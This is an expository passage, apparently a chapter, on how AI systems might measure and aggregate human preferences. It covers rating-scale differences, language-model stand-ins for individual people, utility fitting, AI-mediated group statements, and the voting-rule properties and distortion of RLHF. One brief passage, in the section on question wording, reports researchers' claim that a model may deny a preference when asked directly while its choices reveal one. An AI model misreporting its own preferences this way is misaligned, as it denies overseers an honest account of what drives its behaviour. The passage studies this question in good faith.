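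In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues measured differences in how people use rating scales. They asked more than 3,000 online participants questions that should have the same answer for everyone, so that any differences in the answers would reflect differences in scale use. These differences were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses of well-being.

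Two such questions let us convert one person's numbers into another's. Suppose Rosa and Pavel read descriptions of two lives. Rosa rates the worse one 0.2 and the better one 0.8, while Pavel rates them 0.5 and 0.7. If they agree about how good the lives are and use their scales evenly, his 0.55 means the same as her 0.35. A difference of 0.1 on his scale equals a difference of 0.3 on hers, so in a simple average his preferences count a third as much as they should.

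But Pavel may think the two lives really are nearly equal in value, in which case the conversion exaggerates his preferences. Questions with a factual answer, such as how dark a shade of grey is, avoid this problem, but someone who rates greys cautiously may not rate happiness as cautiously. Range normalisation would give Rosa and Pavel equal ranges, but it would also erase any real difference in how much they care.

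In a large population, such differences in scale use would mostly cancel out if they were unrelated to what people want, but they can change the decision if they are related. Suppose 60 people like Pavel want a bridge and 40 people like Rosa want to keep the ferry, all of them equally strongly. Each of the 60 reports a gap of 0.1 between the two options, for a total of 6. Each of the 40 reports a gap of 0.3, for a total of 12, so the ferry wins. This is a realistic worry because Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varies with demographic characteristics, and people's interests vary with those characteristics too.

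People's numerical ratings of their feelings still predict what they do later. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 survey observations of people in three countries over several decades. The lower people rated their feelings about their partner, job or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later. The relationship was nearly linear, and a single rating predicted leaving better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

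The straight line is some evidence that the steps on such scales are roughly equal in size, at least when measured by people's decisions to leave. It is weaker evidence that Rosa's 0.7 equals Pavel's, because it could appear in a large sample even if half the people used the whole scale and half used only the middle. An AI could reasonably use averages like these to compare two policies that affect similar groups of people. It would have much less justification for taking something from Rosa because Pavel's rating would rise by slightly more than hers would fall.

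### Judging a model against an inconsistent person

A perfect model of someone who reversed their preferences in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment would predict that they choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. A model without this reversal would predict that person's answers less well, but it might be a better guide to what they want. So even if a model predicts a person's answers accurately, an AI may not be right to maximise the model's ratings.

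People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If Pavel picks the bridge 80% of the time, the best possible model will predict his next answer correctly 80% of the time. Researchers therefore need to ask Pavel the same question more than once to judge a model that is right 75% of the time.

Researchers can repeat the human experiments on a model of a person by asking it for both a price and a choice, or by having it rate the same future alongside different alternatives. If the model's answers conflict where the person's don't, the conflict comes from an error in the model. A model that answers consistently may still be wrong about what the person values.

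Researchers can check only some of the model's ratings against people's experience. They can ask someone who is about to move to another town to rate the move beforehand and again two years later, then compare both answers with the model's predictions. For a future that nobody has lived in, they can compare the model's predictions only with what people say about a description of it.

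## Experiments that ask a language model what a person wants

Researchers already make comparisons like this on a small scale. They give a large language model, a program that predicts text, information about a real person, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. A model used this way is often called a "digital twin" of the person. This is the nearest existing test of Hibbard's idea of measuring people's utility by asking models of them, although most of the questions are about politics, personality and money rather than whole futures.

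### Building a stand-in and scoring it

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built stand-ins for 1,052 American adults. They first released the study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and have since rewritten it using a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a widely used questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family), took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. They repeated all three two weeks later.

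To question a stand-in, the researchers give the model the person's interview transcript, their survey answers or both, and tell it to imitate them. They leave out the person's answer to the question they are about to ask, and they dropped survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview or with each other. The stand-in is right whenever it picks the same answer as the person. These are the results for 150 survey questions:

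| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The group's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Stand-in with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Stand-in with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Stand-in with the interview | 69.4% |
| Stand-in with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a stand-in's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A result of 1 means the stand-in matches the person's original answers as often as the person does when asked again two weeks later (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). The best stand-ins here score 72.8/79.5, or 0.92. The 2024 version of the study reported 0.85 for stand-ins built from interviews.

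This ratio makes stand-ins look better than they are, because giving everyone the group's most common answer already scores 0.75 with no knowledge of the individual. The best stand-ins close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with themselves.

The best possible ratio can be higher than 1. Pavel, who picks the bridge 80% of the time, gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but the best model of him always predicts the bridge and is right 80% of the time. A stand-in with a ratio of 1 could therefore be 12 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

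The stand-ins did much worse on the economic games. In one of them, a player decides how much money to share with someone else. With all choices put on a scale from 0 to 1, stand-ins given both the interview and the survey were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The stand-ins also chose the option that earns the most money more often than people do. A long interview evidently gives a model a lot of information about someone's opinions, but it didn't help the model predict what they would give up for others, which an AI would need to know to weigh one person's interests against another's.

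### Less information and newer questions

Few people have given a two-hour interview about their lives, and Hibbard's observing agent would have to learn mostly from what people happen to say and do. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested something closer to this. They gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably help. The models did best with people who scored near the middle on a trait, and often placed very shy or very outgoing people near the middle too. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which were old by 2026, so newer ones might learn more from the same posts.

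A model standing in for a person can also sound like them without accurately predicting what they want. In an experiment described in *Who are you?* (2026), training a model further on someone's messages captured their everyday chat style better than looking up relevant things they had said, but the lookup methods did better on opinions and preferences.

The largest public test began with *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions and repeated 88 of them in a fourth. Language-model stand-ins for these people were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers and 59.2% for random guessing. Random guessing scores this high because the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

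Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they would be to share an article or apply for a job. The results were disappointing:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
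| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the stand-ins' answers track differences between people on a given question. It is 1 if their answers rise and fall exactly with people's own, and 0 if there is no such relationship. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve while accuracy barely changes. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their background might predict 3 for both. Given more information, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by 1, but together they now show which person feels less in control.

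Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these didn't help much. The highest correlation they got from any version was 0.23.

Park and colleagues' better results may come partly from a newer model and partly from easier questions. Predicting someone's survey answers from their other survey answers is easier than predicting their reaction to something new. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used the Twin-2K-500 participants to test whether stand-ins could let researchers question fewer real people. Newer models and more information about each person improved some of the results, but not reliably enough to save researchers much work.

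### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A system can predict a group's answers without data on any of its members. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that uses no interviews or individual records. On survey questions kept out of its training, only about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. But using the national figure for every group would require changing only 5.6%, so a low error is not much evidence of insight even into groups.

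A small example shows how good averages can hide the loss of minority preferences. Suppose 100 people eat in a canteen, and 10 of them are vegetarian. One set of stand-ins predicts that everybody wants meat. Another predicts the right number of vegetarians but picks them at random:

| Stand-ins | Predicted vegetarians | People predicted correctly | Real vegetarians identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants meat | 0 | 90% | 0 of 10 |
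| Right number, picked at random | 10 | 82% on average | 1 of 10 on average |
| Perfect | 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |

The first set is right about more people but misses every vegetarian. The second gets the group result exactly right, though it finds only one of the ten vegetarians. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling answers between people leaves the group result unchanged but removes all information about individuals.

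If the canteen can serve only one dish, the second set is good enough, because an average doesn't depend on who wants what. But if it can serve both, it needs to know who should get which dish. Much of what an AI could do for people, from medical treatment to housing, also requires knowing who should get what.

Real stand-ins can also mispredict a group's overall response. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu with a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the stand-ins did. Even if accepting is the better choice because the vaccine halves the risk, an AI that relied on the stand-ins would expect almost everyone to agree when nearly half would refuse.

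One problem is that stand-ins' answers are too close to the model's default answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, the stand-ins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues largely corrected this with better information. Their best stand-ins' answers matched the person's 73% of the time and those of a model without that information 64% of the time, but still varied only 87% as much as people's.

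If a language model's stand-ins for people are biased toward its default answer, an averaging AI can make a different decision. Suppose a reservoir would raise 90 people's ratings by 0.05 each and flood the homes of 10 others, lowering their ratings by 0.6 each. The gains add up to 4.5 and the losses to 6, so the AI shouldn't build it. Now suppose the model's default answer is a gain of 0.05, and the stand-ins for the 10 are halfway between that answer and the truth. Each stand-in's rating then falls by only 0.275. The losses now add up to 2.75, so the AI builds the reservoir.

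Adding more stand-ins can't correct an error that they all share. Peng and colleagues found that the mean of their stand-ins differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation on average. They calculate that this is roughly as inaccurate as estimating the human mean by asking ten real people.

These errors harm some people more than others. Peng and colleagues found that the stand-ins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. When Park and colleagues used both interviews and surveys, accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. Better information may make stand-ins fairer as well as more accurate, although the difference in accuracy by religious attendance grew.

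### Fitting a utility function to choices

Researchers can ask a model to choose between outcomes, rather than rate them, and then find numbers that fit its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. From the answers, they calculated the probability that the model would pick one outcome over another.

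To turn these probabilities into utilities, they assume that the model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *t*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the choices.

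Suppose every variance is ½, so that the square root is 1. If a language model picks a bridge over a ferry 84% of the time, the bridge's mean utility is 1 higher than the ferry's, because Φ(1) is 0.84. If it picks the ferry over a tunnel 69% of the time, the ferry's mean utility is 0.5 higher than the tunnel's. The model should then pick the bridge over the tunnel 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) is 0.93. If it picks the bridge only 60% of the time, no set of means fits all three results with these variances. With hundreds of outcomes, the accuracy of such predictions shows how consistent the model's choices are.

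Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, which it should equal according to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

These utilities measure the language model's own preferences, not any person's. In one of the paper's best-known results, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This result is not evidence of how many lives Americans or Japanese people would trade.

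One could use the same method on a stand-in by asking the model to choose as Clara would. Mazeika and colleagues did something like this to estimate politicians' views on policy. A good fit would show that the stand-in is consistent, but not that it resembles Clara. It could even be a warning sign, since real people are often inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. If stand-ins drift toward those shared preferences, switching to another model may not remove the error.

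The fitted numbers also depend on how reliably the model chooses, which isn't the same as how strong its preferences are. Suppose Clara's stand-in always chooses £101 over £100 and good health over a serious illness. These choices don't show which difference matters more to her. Gambles can show this, because she would refuse even a small risk of the illness to gain £1.

### When the question changes the answer

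Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o, but added the option "No preference". GPT-4o chose that option every time, for all 11 countries. When they removed it, the model again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that such answers depend largely on how the question is asked, and that calling them deep biases may be a mistake.

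Mazeika and colleagues' paper contains a possible reply. They note that a model may deny having such a preference when asked directly, even though its choices reveal one. "No preference" might therefore be only the polite answer. If a model picks "A" whenever it has no preference, swapping the order of the options should also make those choices cancel out.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone who doesn't care what colour a bus is might still always say "blue" when forced to choose. Their choices would be consistent, so a utility function fitted to them could put blue far above red. GPT-4o may likewise have a real but very weak tendency to favour some countries that forced choices exaggerate. An AI that averages people's utilities needs a measure of how strong each preference is, so it should at least include indifference as a possible output of each person's model. Khan and colleagues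 averaged answers on a scale instead of fitting utilities, so they didn't repeat the original calculation exactly.

Smaller changes to the prompt also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five language models 180 opinion questions, and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between people's answers in different countries. When the models were asked to answer as people from a particular country would, their answers were about twice as far from the human answers as answers from different countries were from one another, even with the better of two sets of instructions.

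The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and imitating a country is different from imitating a person from a two-hour interview. Khan and colleagues accept that models may be stable in particular circumstances. But a shift of 0.1 would be enough to reverse many decisions between a bridge and a ferry. An AI can average over many wordings, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the order of the options, but someone still has to decide which wordings count as the same question.

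### Ratings or choices

Khan and colleagues also compared ratings with choices. They gave models pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural style, such as how individualistic they sounded, and asked them either to compare the two letters or to rate each one separately. Separate ratings tended to cluster near the middle of the scale, while comparisons produced stronger preferences. For three of the six cultural differences tested, the average preference changed significantly between the two methods. The prices people put on options can also conflict with their choices, so a model standing in for a person may give conflicting answers because it is imitating the person correctly or merely because it is reacting to the format.

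Language models often fail to predict a person's exact rating. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) reports a test in which stand-ins predicted how effective individuals would find particular messages. The stand-ins gave the exact rating only a little over 40% of the time. The best version based on GPT-5 got the general direction right between 62% and 72% of the time, depending on the question. This suggests that stand-ins may be more useful for predicting which of two futures someone would prefer than for predicting whether they would rate one at 0.6 or 0.7. Rating scales can still be useful, though, since Peng and colleagues found higher correlations on outcomes that used them.

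Asking for choices between futures takes more questions than asking for ratings. Rating 500 futures takes 500 questions, but comparing every pair takes 124,750. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the number by choosing the pairs likely to be most informative. The AI would also have to repeat each question to estimate the probability of each choice, and would still have to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

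Gambles like the one that measured the utility of Ann's present job also give a number between 0 and 1, and Harsanyi's theorem covers this kind of utility. The AI could start by asking Clara's model whether she would choose a future or a gamble with an even chance of the best and worst possible outcomes. If the model answers that she would choose the future, the AI raises the chance of the best outcome to 75%, and if she would choose the gamble, it lowers the chance to 25%. The AI keeps halving the remaining range and can find her utility for the future to within 0.01 in seven questions.

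Choices between gambles are among the things stand-ins predict badly. In one of Toubia and colleagues' experiments, people chose between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a larger prize. People were divided, and their choices changed between two versions of the question in a way that violates the independence axiom. All the stand-ins chose the safer gamble. Asking such a stand-in seven questions would give a precise number, but the stand-ins for a cautious person and a reckless one might give the same number.

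### Futures that nobody has answered questions about

The futures that matter most to an advanced AI may be very different from anything in the data. Suppose it is considering a world where people live for 300 years and don't have to work. Nobody has experienced such a world, so even the person's own answer about it today may be little better than a guess.

Peng and colleagues found signs that stand-ins do worse when they can't rely on familiar material. People often stick with a preselected option. The stand-ins did this strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think this is probably because the well-known result was in the model's training data. If so, the stand-ins' answers partly reproduced training text about people in general.

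Even accurate stand-ins can depend on data that include the answer or evidence for it. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly gave the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for working out about four in ten. They also got higher accuracy, 75.2%, by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Such training wouldn't be possible for a future that nobody had judged.

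Knowing someone's values in one area may not help much in predicting their values in another. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two of six cultural traits, such as how individualistic people are. The resulting groups matched those based on all six traits barely better than random groups would. This held for both people's answers and models' answers. Individuals may be easier to predict than countries, but an AI couldn't assume so when using Clara's views on ferries to predict her views on living for 300 years.

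Warning signs could include answers that change with the wording of the question, or differences between stand-ins built on different language models. Disagreement would be a good reason for caution, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the stand-ins are accurate, since different models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes.

### Would a model of a person have interests?

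One commenter on Dolores's post objected that the models of people might themselves be people, in which case asking them questions could harm them. If a model of Clara really experienced a disaster while judging it, the model would suffer even if the AI then prevented the disaster.

Accurate predictions alone aren't evidence that a stand-in has experiences. Park and colleagues also predicted survey answers using decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple tests on their other answers. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best stand-ins built by giving a language model both interviews and surveys. Hardly anyone would think a decision tree has interests. Today's stand-ins are more complicated, but they too can answer a survey question without living through anything it describes.

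However, the decision trees had an advantage because they learned from other people's answers to the same question. For a future unlike any that people have judged, an AI might have to work out in much more detail how Clara would think and feel. The objection is therefore more serious where data is scarce.

The number of simulations could also be enormous. If an AI sent a detailed model of Clara on a one-hour tour of each of a million possible futures, the tours would add up to 114 years. Many of these futures would be terrible, since the AI has to consider bad options to reject them. Clara might want the AI to be this thorough, but her model might not want to go on the tours. If the model's interests count, asking only Clara isn't enough to decide whether to run them.

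The AI could reduce the risk by using written descriptions instead of tours, or by using simple predictors to rule out most futures before running detailed models. Simple predictors would probably be least reliable for unusual futures, so the AI might reject some that people would have loved.

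## Systems that learn and combine many people's preferences

Models of individual people come closer to the average bounded utility objective when someone adds up the models' answers and acts on the total. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind did this on a small scale to choose a paragraph of text.

### Writing a statement for a divided group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that writes a statement on a political question for people who disagree about it. Four or five people in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. The system then worked in three steps:

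1. A language model called Chinchilla read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, read one person's opinion and one candidate, and gave a score for how much that person would agree. It did this for every person and every candidate.
3. The system averaged the scores and showed the group the candidate with the highest average.

This closely resembles the average bounded utility objective, with paragraphs in place of futures. The main differences are that the scores had no fixed limits and that the model of each person was based on a single paragraph of opinion.

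In total, 3,211 people in 746 groups rated statements on a seven-point scale. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without extra training. Participants rated the best of its statements above the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, although the members had not written those opinions to win agreement. On questions that had split the group, 41% of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

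The researchers isolated the effect of the averaging by comparing the chosen statement with a single statement from the same trained model, produced without scoring or selection. The chosen statement still did better, but by a much smaller margin, winning about 59% of the time. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore seems to have come from training it to write better statements.

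The statements reflected the particular people in the group. When the system secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but they rated its quality about the same.

Bakker and colleagues also tried different ways of combining the scores, using the formula

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

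where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement. Setting α to 0 gives the average. As α grows, the lowest score matters more and more, until only the minimum counts. At α = 1, the formula becomes the *n*th root of the product of the scores.

When new groups rated statements chosen by the average, the product and the minimum, no rule did best by its own standard. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the average had a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum rule, even though the minimum rule was meant to raise that rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raised the agreement of the least satisfied members, so the rules had similar effects.

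The training method may also be a cause. The reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, which show how far apart that person's scores should be but not how high they should be overall. Adding 3 to all of one person's scores would not change how well the model fits the data or which statement has the highest average. But it could change who appears least satisfied, so the minimum rule may have been protecting the wrong person.

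### Using rankings instead of scores

The successor to this system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes statements from people's opinions, lets them criticise the result, and writes new versions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The paper also reports that groups were less divided after the process, whereas sharing opinions alone had no such effect.

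The Habermas Machine combines people's rankings of the candidate statements using a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze, instead of averaging scores. If one statement beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, the rule chooses it. The two methods can give different results. Suppose three people rate statement X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while two people rate X at 0.2 and Y at 0.9. X wins the vote by three to two, but Y has the higher average, 0.66 against 0.44. Using rankings avoids having to compare one person's scale with another's, but it loses the information that the two people care much more about the choice.

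Tessler and colleagues found that participants often moved towards a shared position. That may be a good result of a discussion, but an AI that maximised agreement would have as much reason to bring people's views together by pressure as by good arguments.

Both systems are now fairly old. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the Habermas Machine wrote in seconds what took human mediators several minutes, but that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well such tools support deliberation.

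### Several statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) handle disagreement differently, by producing a short list of statements so that people with different views can each have one that represents them. They ask a language model how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, much as Hibbard's agent gets a number from a model of Clara. They also ask it for a new statement that a large enough part of a group would rate highly.

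Suppose 100 people need five statements. The method looks for a group of 20 people and a statement they would all rate as highly as possible, assigns the statement to that group, and repeats with the remaining 80. If the model answers every query correctly, the list is guaranteed to meet a fairness condition. Whenever 20 people would all rate the same statement at 0.8 or more, at least one of them gets a statement that he or she rates at 0.8 or more. The same holds for every other threshold.

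This guarantee still compares people's ratings, although it doesn't add them up. Suppose a different statement would raise Rosa's rating from 0.2 to 0.5 and Pavel's from 0.6 to 0.7. Both would gain, but no single threshold is above both old ratings and at or below both new ones, so a group that includes both of them has no claim to that statement. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee, covering every case in which a whole group would gain, is sometimes impossible.

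In a test of the method on abortion policy, a language model turned the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, and the researchers matched each statement to 20 people in a new sample of 100. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the approach to statements of varying lengths. It uses GPT-4o to answer the queries and tests the method on proposals for improving a city and on drug reviews.

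Such a list works because each person has their own statement, so people can disagree without conflict. An AI can also accommodate disagreement when it can give people different things, such as meals in a canteen. But it can't give five groups different climates, and the list doesn't determine whose preferences should prevail when the AI has to choose one.

### The voting rule hidden in chatbot training

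Most chatbots are trained without a separate model of each person. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and pool everyone's choices. They fit one reward model to the pooled data and train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually assumes that

$$\Pr(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

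where *r*(*a*) is the reward for answer *a*. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, people should choose it 73% of the time. The formula treats all the choices as if they came from one person, although the people who made them may want quite different things.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the learned rewards rank answers by their Borda count if there is enough data and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the alternatives. In elections, the equivalent is to give each candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them.

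One of their examples concerns a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not hear about grants for poorer students. Suppose 70 well-off students and 30 poorer ones rate three topics that the chatbot could start with:

| Topic | 70 well-off students | 30 poorer students | Average rating | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
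| Campus life | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Grants | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The 70 students prefer essays to both other topics, and the 30 prefer essays to one of the two, so essays win 170 of 200 comparisons. Grants have the highest average rating but the lowest Borda count. If the ratings share a common unit, training the chatbot with the reward model would therefore make it avoid the topic that does the most good.

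If they don't, it is less clear that the reward model is wrong. Range normalisation would stretch the well-off students' ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. Grants would then average 0.30 and essays 0.73, so essays would win under averaging too. To say that grants should win, we have to judge that the poorer students need them more than the well-off students want to hear about something else. That seems obvious here because we know what the grants are for, but the reward model is trained only on the choices.

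The Borda count can be seen as another way to put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. It replaces each person's rating of an option with the share of the other options they rank below it, then averages these shares across people. This makes the steps between neighbouring options in a ranking equal for everyone, however strongly they feel.

Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins, also makes the result depend on which options are listed. Suppose 60 people prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one, so the short answer wins. Then a slightly worse copy of the long answer is added, which everyone ranks just below the original. The short answer still wins 60% of its comparisons, for a score of 0.6. The long answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the copy, so it now comes first with a score of 0.7. Averages of range-normalised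 utilities would hardly change. Developers often use a chatbot's own answers as the options, so its existing habits can affect which answers win.

### What can't be learned from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. If people always choose what they prefer, someone who rates two answers at 1 and 0 makes the same choice as someone who rates them at 0.6 and 0.5, so the two cannot be distinguished in the pooled data.

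The reward model still ranks options correctly if people's ratings vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently across options. The grants example violates this condition because students disagree much more about grants than about essays.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A student who wants essays to win can rank the closest rival to essays last, even behind a topic the student likes less. A company that pays people to compare answers would struggle to detect this, since an honest person could give the same ranking.

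Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that a single score hides. They tested it on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from judgements of helpfulness, and 77% when it learned only from judgements of harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% when the model learned from both.

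They then ranked answers by the low end of their predicted scores. For prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of the new method. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% against 68%. Ranking by the low end is useful when a low score means an answer is dangerous. But in the grants example, it would count against the grants, because most students rate them low.

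### How far the average can fall

People don't always choose the option they prefer, and their mistakes can reveal how strongly they feel. Someone who rates two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 will sometimes pick the worse one, while someone who rates them at 1 and 0 hardly ever will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this helps when the goal is the highest average of utilities between 0 and 1. They assume that a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability

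$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

where *u* is that person's utility function and a higher β means more reliable choices.

They measure a method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method may get only half of what was possible. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

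$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. RLHF's distortion is at most *D*² if the chatbot is free to give any answer:

| β | Chance of choosing an option rated 1 over one rated 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

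The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because once someone almost always picks their favourite, a stronger preference can't make them pick it much more often. With β = 5, a difference of 0.1 between two ratings raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 62%. A difference of 1, ten times as large, raises it from 50% to 99%, which is only about four times the increase.

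Suppose 20% of people rate one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% rate that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first answer has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But with β = 5, the first answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others, and the others win half of their comparisons with one another. Someone who sees only one choice from each person cannot tell which answer has the highest average utility.

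Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, *D*. It chooses an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat more than half the time. The chosen mixture must therefore win at least half of its comparisons with the answer that has the highest average utility. Since the chance of winning a comparison depends on people's utilities, the mixture's average utility can't be too far below that answer's.

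Developers usually limit how far training can change a chatbot, and RLHF can do much worse when they do. Suppose 97% of people rate answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% rate B at 1 and A and C at 0. C comes from a different chatbot and appears in comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. The chatbot in training hardly ever writes answers like C and can't change enough to write them often, so it has to give either A or B.

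With β = 5, B beats C 3.6% of the time, because of its few enthusiasts, and A beats C 3.2% of the time. Comparisons with C dominate the data, so the reward model scores B above A. The chatbot learns to answer B, although B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19, and A would beat B in about 71% of direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. If the people collecting the data choose which pairs to compare in certain ways, the distortion has no limit.

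The same problem could affect public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, fits the same type of model to their votes. Its top chatbot could therefore be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

These bounds describe the worst case and don't show that today's chatbots are near it. They apply to the average over the whole population, so a method could meet them while serving a small group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) covers guarantees for groups.

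The results give a good reason to model people individually. With enough comparisons from each person, a system can work out the differences between that person's utilities, and then calculate the average across everyone. But this relies on β being the same for everyone. Suppose Rosa and Pavel care equally about their choices, but Pavel often clicks carelessly. The system will infer from his mistakes that his preferences are weak, and give them less weight in the average. So assuming a common β, which looks like an assumption about error, is a way of comparing utility between people.

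### Adding rewards with different units

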